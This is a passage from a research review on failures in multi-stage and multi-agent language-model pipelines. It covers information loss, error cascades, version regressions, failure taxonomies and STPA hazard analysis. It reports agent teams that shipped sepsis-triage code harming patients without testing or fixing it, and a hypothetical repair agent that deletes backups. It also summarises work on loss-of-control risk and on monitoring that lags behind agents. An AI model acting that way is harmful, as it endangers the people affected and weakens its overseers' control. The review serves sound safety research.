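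Longer input might have helped the models regardless of its content. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all the words of the problem with blanks, which kept at least 60% of the added length. Accuracy then fell by 0.5 to 1 point on all three models tested. This supports the view that the missing content causes the tax, but Bu and colleagues ran the test only on GSM-Hard, not on MATH-500, where the tax was largest. They also did not test whether the restricted pipeline would catch up if it could use the same amount of computation for something else, such as a second attempt.

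### What one instruction leaves out

The first stage's list loses information even when every number in it is correct. Suppose Anna has 3 more apples than Ben, and together they have 15. If the first stage is instructed to list the quantities and the question, it can follow that instruction by writing "3 apples, 15 apples; how many does Anna have?" This list doesn't show that 3 is a difference and 15 is a total, so the next stage might subtract 3 from 15 and answer 12 instead of 9.

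Bu and colleagues varied this instruction in a three-stage pipeline, asking for the quantities alone or with "every relationship stated between them", and for a list or prose. The table shows the tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| Content | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Rewriting one instruction changed the tax by 32 points. When a stage wrote a list, asking it to keep the relationships lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

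The wording of the instructions also affected the tax, for reasons that are harder to explain. In the same three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues rewrote the instructions without mathematical vocabulary. This change alone cut the tax on MATH-500 by between 11.5 and 35 points for each of the seven models that had one. In a four-stage pipeline, the tax remained on four of five models after similar rewording. A developer therefore can't assume that a tax measured with one set of instructions will be the same with another.

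### Where a repair helps

If only one stage can see the original problem again, the earliest one isn't always the best choice, even though every later stage depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline that lost information mainly between its second and third stages. On all seven models and both collections, showing the problem to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it only to the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25 points gained by showing it to every stage. Showing it only to the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

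The repair should come after the loss because the second stage still has to condense whatever it receives. On MATH-500, giving the second stage the problem led to worse results than no repair for all seven models, but on GSM-Hard it did so for only three.

Bu and colleagues also recorded a more ambitious prediction before they ran two new pipelines. They expected a condensed message to harm a stage that could only write down the arithmetic, but not one that could reconstruct what was missing by reasoning step by step. One of these pipelines gave the same kind of condensed message to a stage of each type. For each stage, the table shows how many points accuracy on GSM-Hard rose when only that stage received the original problem.

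| Model | Stage that only writes arithmetic | Stage that can reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| gemma-3-12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The prediction failed on every model, because the stage that could reason depended more on having the problem. That stage also did most of the solving, which may be the reason, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of being able to reason. The other new pipeline was expected to have no tax because every message kept enough information, but three of the four models had a tax of 6 to 10.5 points. Developers therefore can't yet tell from the instructions alone which stage will do worse, and have to test the stages one at a time.

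Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, where losing one relationship can make an answer wrong. The accuracy loss was smaller on a simple word puzzle in all four comparisons, but these involved only two models. Newer small models still lost accuracy. For example, gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems in one call but lost 37 points when its stages were not given the problem.

### Correcting the module most to blame

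Yoon and Kim (2026) found in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* that correcting the stage that causes most of the failures can backfire. They studied an online shop's customer-service agent, which has four modules. A query rewriter clarifies the customer's request, a planner works out what to do, a router chooses a tool, and a response generator writes the reply.

To find the weakest module, Yoon and Kim replaced each module's output in turn with a better one from a stronger model and reran the later modules. An AI judge rated the mistakes, and Yoon and Kim combined the ratings into a failure score. Replacing the router's output lowered the score most with each of three base models.

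They then added five correction examples to one module's instructions, each showing an input, the wrong output and the right one. The table shows how the failure score changed.

| Base model | Score before | Examples in the router | Examples in the query rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 3.69 | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32b | 3.53 | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.60 | −0.01 | −0.40 |

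Correcting the router made two of the three agents worse, while correcting the query rewriter lowered the score of all three. The difference between the two repairs was statistically significant for gpt-4o-mini and Qwen3-32b. But the improvement from correcting the rewriter was not significant by itself for any agent after Yoon and Kim adjusted for the number of comparisons. The largest harm is the least certain, because the Qwen3-32b test used only 49 tasks and its examples came from gpt-4o-mini's mistakes.

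Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones, so removing those errors disrupts the later modules. They call this implicit arrangement a "linguistic contract". For example, a response generator might work well with a router that gives item names instead of catalogue numbers, then do worse when the router starts giving numbers.

Yoon and Kim's own data suggest a simpler explanation, that the examples made the router itself worse. The router chooses the first tool before the response generator runs, and after the correction the share of tasks in which the agent chose the right first tool fell from 37.8% to 33.3% with gpt-4o-mini and from 44.9% to 24.5% with Qwen3-32b. When Yoon and Kim replaced the router's output with the correct one, the score improved by 2.0 with gpt-4o-mini and 1.8 with Llama 4 Scout, more than with any other change. If the response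 generator had relied on the router's errors, correct output should have lowered the score.

They also report that the two agents harmed by the correction scored 98% and 96% on a measure of adaptation, while the third scored 0%. But this measure counts the tasks in which the router helps the final result more when it receives better input, so a router could score highly just because it works better with a clearer request.

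The harm came only from adding correction examples. Giving the router a stronger model or rewriting its instructions left the failure score about the same. The results therefore do not support a general rule against repairing the weakest module, but a developer should test any repair on the whole agent, even when the diagnosis is right.

### Do errors grow or die out?

An error that gets past one stage can disappear, survive or produce further errors. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a pipeline and followed them. Language models played a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, and each saw only the text from the one before. The researcher extracted figures from company accounts for 140 questions, and a program then altered 346 of those figures, for instance by changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%.

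An analyst who receives a wrong cost figure will calculate a wrong growth rate from it, and the writer may then invent a reason for the growth. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the accounts, detected 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline hides errors. Some of the decline may instead occur because later agents drop wrong figures from the text. In a second experiment, with a different model, only 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report when nothing checked for them.

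In that second experiment, a program compared the figures in the text with reference data. A check after the last agent left 58.4% of the errors in place, while checks after every agent reduced this to 16.2%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of early checking, since the check at the end could flag an error but had no later agent to correct it. In about a third of the cases that early checks caught, the next agent removed the incorrect figure without supplying the correct one. The reports' average quality rating was also lower with early checks, at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the check at the end.

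Errors that arise naturally can behave differently. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of language models on questions from ten fields. They planted no errors in these main tests, and each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents apparently removed or weakened some correct statements along with the unsupported ones.

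The comparison is consistent with the results of Bu and colleagues, but it does not establish that errors die out when agents can see the original question, because neither study isolates that effect. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures, and a planted error may be harder to notice than a natural one because it looks like an ordinary figure from the accounts.

When agents can also write back to earlier ones, an error may spread through the whole group. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, give a condition for this. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a false claim from one colleague in a round, and δ the chance that an agent that holds the claim drops it. The number ρ describes how the agents are connected, and equals k if each one reads the messages of k others. While few agents hold the claim, their number changes each round by a factor of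 about

1 − δ + β × ρ,

so the error spreads if β × ρ is greater than δ. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.2. If each agent reads three others, the factor is 1.1 and the error spreads. If each reads only one, the factor is 0.9 and the error dies out. In a chain that only runs forwards, ρ is zero, so this kind of growth is impossible, although the error can still travel to the last agent.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to experiments with planted errors. For a decentralised group, they estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, which means agents adopted the planted claim far more readily than they dropped it. The claim eventually reached about 98% of the agents. Because these estimates come from particular planted claims, they do not show how readily agents would adopt each other's natural mistakes.

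### Updates that undo old successes

A pipeline can also fail because someone replaces one of its models with a better one. A *negative flip* is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's successes that the new version loses:

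negative flip rate = P(new version wrong | old version right).

Suppose the old version handles 70 of 100 requests correctly. The new version fixes 15 of the 30 failures but fails on 7 requests that the old one handled correctly. Accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, and the negative flip rate is 7/70, or 10%. A developer may have built safeguards for the 30 known failures, but has none for the 7 new ones.

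Sheng and Lu give the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the expected answer, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu also tried to predict flips from signs such as the new model's confidence, but no sign worked well across all tasks and updates.

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question again, so a single change from right to wrong may be chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to each model ten times. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but accuracy reliably fell on 12.7% of the questions and reliably rose on 15.3%. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average rose by 1.6 points. The paper's figures for this update are inconsistent, and imply that accuracy fell on either 10.3% or 13.5% of the questions. Comparing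 single answers from the two Llama models missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable.

In a further check, Cacioli randomly swapped the labels of the old and new versions. The number of questions on which Qwen got worse was within the range this produced. But swapping the labels for a question turns an improvement into an equally large loss, so the check mainly shows whether improvements outnumber losses, and Qwen's losses could still be real. A better reason for caution is that all four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

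Larger commercial models show the same mixture. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examined three upgrades between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by asking each model 900 questions 50 times each. The questions tested scientific knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Every upgrade brought reliable improvements and reliable losses in all three areas. In the latest upgrade, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but only 0.04 under looser marking. A person might never notice such a difference, but a program that expects an exact format could reject the answer.

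Negative flips can also occur in the parts of a pipeline that supply a language model with information. Many pipelines use a *retriever*, a search program that finds relevant passages for the model to read. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a traditional keyword retriever with each of three newer ones. With ten passages per question, one new retriever found relevant text for 2,959 of the 3,452 questions in a collection. The keyword retriever had found it for only 1,600, but the new one failed on 63 of those. When only the top passage counted, the new retrievers failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions for which the keyword retriever had succeeded, depending on the retriever and the collection.

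The loss also depends on what the next stage needs. One collection contains questions that require several passages. When the new retrievers returned ten passages, they lost about 2% of the earlier successes if one relevant passage was enough, but 12% to 17% if all the relevant passages were needed. Irankhah and Arif gave some of the retrieved passages to a small language model and found that some retrieval losses led to wrong answers.

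### When the provider makes the change

Developers who rent a model from a provider can't always decide when to update, because providers withdraw old models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that this happens about every 12 months. Testing a replacement is difficult because instructions written for the old model may not suit the new one, so a poor result may come from either the new model or the old instructions.

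In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how developers respond when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google withdraws a model. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced withdrawn models, and matched 5,139 of these changes to an official announcement. Among replacements for models that had been shut down by the time of the study, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. Of the late replacements that two reviewers confirmed as genuine, only 40% repaired a broken product, while 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault. The search terms included an error message that appears when a model is missing, so the sample may overrepresent projects that noticed the shutdown only when something failed.

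Developers tended to act earlier when they had longer notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 89% of the replacements for its models came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and about 13% of replacements came late. That change required developers to rewrite their code instead of just changing a model's name, which may also have encouraged them to plan.

Reviewers found that applications had failed without an obvious error in about 8% of the genuine replacements. In one dog-breed identifier, the error-handling code returned "Golden Retriever" for every failed request. Changing the model's name did not always restore service, because some new models rejected settings that the old ones had accepted. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check whether what worked before still works.

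Providers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, although developers were still calling the same model in the same way. Chishti and colleagues also tried 25 programming requests on several Claude models by hand. Some models added explanations when asked only for code, and one wrapped its answers in extra data. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect a silent update, but they made only three to five attempts per request, so ordinary variation between answers could also explain the change.

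## How many failures come from interaction and how many from the parts?

Individual accidents show that sound parts can fail together, but they don't show how often this happens compared with failures inside a single part. Software engineers tried to count both kinds of failure decades before anyone connected AI agents to each other, and their figures differ widely.

### Counts from conventional software

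Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects, and sorted the faults into four kinds:

- *behavioural faults*, where the software performs a required function incorrectly
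- *operating faults*, where it omits a required operation, often a check that incoming data are reasonable
- *conditional faults*, where a limit or condition has the wrong value
- *interface faults*, where it interacts incorrectly with another component

Behavioural faults made up 52% of the total on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, so interface faults cannot have been much more than half on either spacecraft.

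Lutz also looked for the human mistake behind each fault. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. The other three kinds came mainly from errors in recognising or understanding requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this sort involved a missing requirement.

These causes make it hard to separate interaction failures from failures of the parts. In Lutz's scheme, a missing check on incoming data is an operating fault. The unprotected number conversion on Ariane 5 would probably count as one, although the danger came from a mismatch between the rocket and the software. The sample is also weighted towards interaction faults, because programmers usually test modules separately before integration and remove many of the mistakes inside them.

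Other counts vary more. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, cite two earlier studies, in which interface faults made up 68% of the total in a large system and 39% in a medium-sized one. Their own survey, of an AT&T system with more than a million lines of code, shows how uncertain such figures are. Developers filled in questionnaires one to nine months after the repairs, about a third of the questionnaires never came back, and managers allowed no checks on the answers. When no category clearly fitted, developers had to use their own judgement. In 15.9% of the reports, nothing was wrong with the software and a user had misunderstood an interface or function. Analysts might disagree about whether to count those as interaction failures.

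Lockheed Martin's engineers had similar trouble when they reviewed software problems from many programmes and identified 130 root causes. An article published by NASA (2013) traces most of these to a poor understanding of a function or interface, not to coding errors. But the team could not definitively link the large majority of the causes, according to slides also published by NASA (2013). Several participants later noticed a pattern, the importance of interfaces.

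### The MAST count

The best-known count of failures in AI agent systems comes from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It covers seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company. The systems used models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which newer models have since replaced.

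Six experts read records of the agents' work and built the categories from what they saw. They measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.88. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, for example, that means agreeing in 94% of cases. A language model, which reached a kappa of 0.77 with the experts, made it possible to label 1,642 records.

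The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. In the final version of the paper, about 44% of failures concern the system's design, 32% are "inter-agent misalignment", and 24% concern checking the result. In an earlier version, based on about 200 records, inter-agent misalignment accounted for 36.9% of failures, the figure Yang and colleagues cite.

A high kappa shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the groups separate interaction from faults in the parts. Excluding cases where an agent acted against its own reasoning (13.2% of all failures) reduces inter-agent misalignment from 32% to 19%. Failures of checking could arguably count as interaction, since one agent often accepts another's faulty work, and adding that group raises the share to 56%. The share of failures attributed to interaction therefore ranges from about a fifth to more than half, depending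 on how these cases are classified.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found real evidence. The paper classifies this as inadequate checking, although the failure occurred between stages. In another case, the agents converged on a middle value, and no single MAST label fitted.

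*ToMAS* reports that misalignment between agents persists even when developers define the agents' roles more clearly, but it relies on earlier studies for this. It therefore doesn't show whether the shares have changed with newer models.

### Why a share of failures is weak evidence

Any count of interaction failures depends on where someone draws the boundaries between parts. Suppose a shop's summarising model leaves out a date, so its refund agent pays the wrong customer. This is an interaction failure if the shop treats the two as separate components, but a component failure if it buys them together as one "refund service". Many failures also have several causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure, and the shares need not add up to 100%.

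The share of failures due to interaction can also rise while the risk from interaction stays the same. Suppose a system fails 100 times in a million runs, 90 times because of a faulty part and 10 times because of interaction. If engineers improve the parts until they cause only 10 failures, the share due to interaction rises from 10% to 50%, although interaction still causes 10 failures.

Another problem is that some samples contain only failures. *Understanding Communication Failures* examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignored each other's messages in 30% of those runs, that would suggest a link to failure only if they did so less often in successful runs. Silo-Bench avoids this problem by classifying successful runs too. Researchers also usually choose the tasks, so the mix of failures on a benchmark may differ from the mix in ordinary use.

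### The same prompts in different groups

Researchers can isolate the effect of interaction, without labelling any mistakes, by keeping the model and the task the same and changing only how the agents are connected. Vaid's experiments on cheating did this by varying what each agent saw of the others' work.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment on groups of nine agents. Each agent could choose A, choose B or wait. The group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Each agent's prompt contained a random number. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different number. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

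With one of the models, mixing the numbers barely changed the total number of A choices, from 160 of 216 to 158. But the choices were now better distributed within groups, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job. An average of 6.6 A choices per group is close to ideal, but it can also arise when some groups choose only A and others choose it too rarely. Testing the agents one by one would have shown almost no difference. The result depends on one set of 24 random numbers, and the task is much simpler than most real work.

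### Teams that leave safety to someone else

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running the same model. The team's manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a programmer. They repeated the comparison with five Claude models, usually running each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 patients and catching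 at most half of the cases, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

In the other task, they wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles while avoiding misinformation and attracting many views. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

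| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

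Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another language model checked the agents' records for three behaviours: testing the complete program, discovering that it would harm patients, and trying to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in all three behaviours, the estimated difference was only 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap. Attempts to fix the problem mattered most, since accounting for testing and discovery alone reduced the difference only to 16.8 points.

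The same analysis estimated how much each change to the team raised its safety score on the sepsis task:

| Arrangement | Gain over the plain team | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

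The safety lead was a programmer with authority to change any module. The manager wrote the document, which set out safety requirements for the whole system. The document seems to have made the programmers more cautious within their own modules without making them test more. The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

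The 84% figure is uncertain because the model that read the records had already been given the number of sepsis cases the program missed, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. A lower safety score also partly reflects a different choice between conflicting goals, since a team that caught fewer cases spent less money. On the news task, the safety goal was impossible to meet even on its own, because half of the 90 articles were misinformation. Any list of 50 had to include at least five of them, or 10%, when the limit was 5%. These problems with the goals affected single agents and teams alike, so they don't explain the gap, but they make it hard to apply its size to tasks with achievable goals.

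### One agent for everyone or one each

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents all worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people. They compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent, and tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. The scenarios fell into four settings:

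- researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs
- programmers sharing test machines before a release deadline
- urgent patients seeking appointments at a fully booked clinic
- friends or travellers sharing a food order or a booking

In the shared orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. The table gives scores for the other three settings as a percentage of the best possible result. Its last two columns split the shortfall into the loss with a single agent and the additional loss when each user had an agent.

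| Setting | Model | One agent for all | One agent each | Lost by the single agent | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 36 | 34 |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 68 | 20 |
| Release deadline | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 | 8 | 11 |
| Release deadline | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 | 7 | 15 |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84.3 | 70.5 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74.2 | 65.3 | 25.8 | 8.9 |

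The further loss makes up between 23% and 68% of the total shortfall, depending on the model and the setting. This is closer to a fair estimate than any count of labels, but the range is wide and the division is rough. The single agent started with every user's request, while each team member started with only one, so some of the further loss may come from missing information.

The agents failed for different reasons in different settings. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With shared orders, the problem resembled a stale read. The user's request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams successfully booked 69.5% of urgent patients when the agents could message each other and 81.0%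 when they couldn't.

Some clinic failures came from the agents' own habits. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on same-day visits, act on information from other callers and book before ending a call, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent's rate was lower, at 84.3%, but it had not received these instructions, which might have helped it too.

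Testing a repair also requires a control, because some failed runs succeed when repeated without it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, but 45.5% succeeded when rerun without it, so only about 28 percentage points of the improvement can be credited to the rule.

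### What a fair estimate would need

To estimate this fairly, engineers would test the same parts on the same tasks, first alone and then together. Suppose a pipeline has two stages. Tested alone on a fair sample of inputs that meet its assumptions, the first stage fails on 1% of tasks and the second on 2%. If every failure began inside a stage, the pipeline would fail on at most 3% of tasks. If it actually fails on 8%, at least 5 percentage points must come from the connection, for example because the first stage's correct outputs include some that the second can't handle. The true share could be higher, since one stage sometimes makes up for another's mistake.

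For this calculation, the engineers need to fix the boundaries of the parts in advance and count successful runs as well as failures, but they don't need to judge who was to blame. The single agent and the team should also get the same amount of computation. According to *ToMAS*, simpler systems generally do better than teams under those conditions.

Neither *Aligning AI Teams* nor *Worse Together* meets all these conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure how often each programmer's module failed alone. Paliskara and colleagues came closer in the computing and release settings, where they also tested one agent working for one user with nobody else competing. In the computing task, teams of eight and sixteen also did worse than this agent, so the jobs were not too hard for it. Such tests require a lot of computation. Running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about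 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

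## How can interaction failures be found before deployment?

Testing parts alone and then together shows how often connecting them causes problems, but only in the situations that arise during the tests. To look for failures nobody has seen yet, engineers can analyse the design on paper, use a computer to search a simplified model of it, or plant errors in the pipeline and track them.

### STPA on a small pipeline

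Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is done on paper. It treats safety as a problem of control, so analysts look for commands that could be dangerous in some situation, whether or not a part has broken. Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the method into four steps, which a small AI pipeline can illustrate.

Suppose an online shop runs on one server. When customers' requests start to fail, a diagnosis agent reads the server's logs and writes a report. A repair agent reads the report and changes the server. A monitor, which is an ordinary program, measures the share of requests that fail and can undo the latest change.

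**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The analysts list what the people involved want to avoid losing, such as sales and customers' orders. They then list the hazards that would cause such losses in the worst surroundings. Two are enough here:

- H1: the server keeps failing customers' requests.
- H2: the shop has no recent backup of its orders.

H2 does no harm unless the main disk also fails, but STPA assumes that the disk might fail. A hazard should not name a part or a cause. For example, "The monitor crashes" would be a poor hazard because it would draw attention away from everything else that could leave the server failing.

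In step 2, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what information comes back. Here the repair agent and the monitor both send commands to the server. The diagnosis agent receives the logs, the monitor receives the failure rate, and the repair agent receives only the report. The drawing already shows a problem, because two controllers can change the same server and neither learns what the other has done. Leveson and Thomas point out that this step alone can reveal such conflicts.

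**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| Command | Missing | Given when it does harm | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The agent does nothing while requests fail (H1) | The agent deletes backups to free space on a disk that isn't full (H2) | The agent applies a fix for a fault that has since changed (H1) | The agent stops copying a backup halfway (H2) |
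| Undo | The monitor leaves a harmful change in place (H1) | The monitor removes a fix that needs more time to work (H1) | The monitor's command arrives after a newer change (H1) | Does not apply, because undoing is a single command |

In **step 4**, the analysts work out loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could come about. Three entries in the table lead to the three mechanisms of feedback loops, race conditions and shifted inputs.

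The *feedback loop* comes from removing a fix too soon. Suppose a fix takes five minutes to bring the failure rate down, but the monitor undoes any change if the rate is still high after three. The diagnosis agent then finds the original fault again and writes the same report, and a minute later the repair agent reapplies the fix. This cycle repeats every four minutes, so the fix never stays in place long enough to work.

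The *race condition* comes from a late undo command. The repair agent makes change A, which doesn't help. The monitor reads a high failure rate and prepares to undo the latest change. Before the undo command arrives, the repair agent makes change B, which fixes the fault immediately. The command then removes B and leaves A in place.

The *shifted input* causes the repair agent to delete the backups. Engineers test the repair agent on reports that name one confirmed cause, then improve the diagnosis agent so that its reports also mention causes it has not ruled out. In one accurate report, the diagnosis agent confirms a memory fault and adds that the disk might be full. The repair agent treats both as confirmed and deletes the backups.

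Each scenario gives the engineers a requirement. For example, an undo command must name the change it is meant to remove. But the table only prompts the analysts to ask about timing. They would find the feedback loop only if they knew, or thought to ask, how long a fix takes and how long the monitor waits.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Engineers have long used two other methods. *Fault tree analysis* starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from each part, lists the ways it can fail and traces the consequences. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found every cause the older methods found, and more, at much lower cost, but two independent studies are less favourable to STPA.

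In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three teams. Each team used all three methods, one per system, on a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The teams had two hours per system to list safety requirements for the software.

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of the kinds of requirement covered | Average time |
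|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

For these beginners, STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA but took about a quarter longer. The first column, which the paper calls recall, adds up to 100%, so it compares how many requirements each method produced and does not show what share of the real requirements any method found.

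Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Eight of the FMEA hazards had no counterpart in the STPA list, so STPA does not always cover what older methods do. FMEA missed 11 of the STPA hazards according to the paper's mapping, although its diagram gives nine.

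The difference was small even for interactions between components, the kind of hazard STPA is designed to find. The paper's percentages imply that STPA found about five such hazards, including the three that FMEA found. This result favours STPA, but the numbers are too small to support a general claim.

### STPA on AI systems

Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to AI agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes scenarios for an agent that flags conversations which might reveal a threat. In one, the agent learns that flagging every use of a certain term, as instructed, would create more false alarms than anyone could screen. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse safety. The hazards include the tool emailing a report before anyone has resolved the errors in it,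 and two documents coming from different versions of the model without any warning.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a typical AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They combined STPA with two related methods and relied on public documents. One hazard they identified is that safeguards no longer match what the current model can do. They also found that a correct intervention can fail because it comes too late, and they question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with agents. The published rules authorize someone to expand the use of a model before an audit, but don't give anyone matching authority to restrict it. They treat this as a gap in the public record, because the company may have assigned that authority without publishing it.

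These uses also show a limit of STPA, which is that it yields no probabilities. Analysts can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss, but a shop that can prevent only one of the three server failures would not learn which is most likely. FMEA at least includes a rough score for how often a failure occurs. Carlucci and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate the probability of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, partly because it has never happened.

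The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and list different hazards from the same documents. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, called earlier uses of STPA ad hoc and introduced a formal procedure that computers can partly carry out. The procedure makes the analysis more systematic, but people still have to choose which losses to consider and decide what belongs in the system.

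Analysts also cannot prove that their list is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but these types are only the table's headings. An analyst can consider all four and still not think of a report that lists unconfirmed causes.

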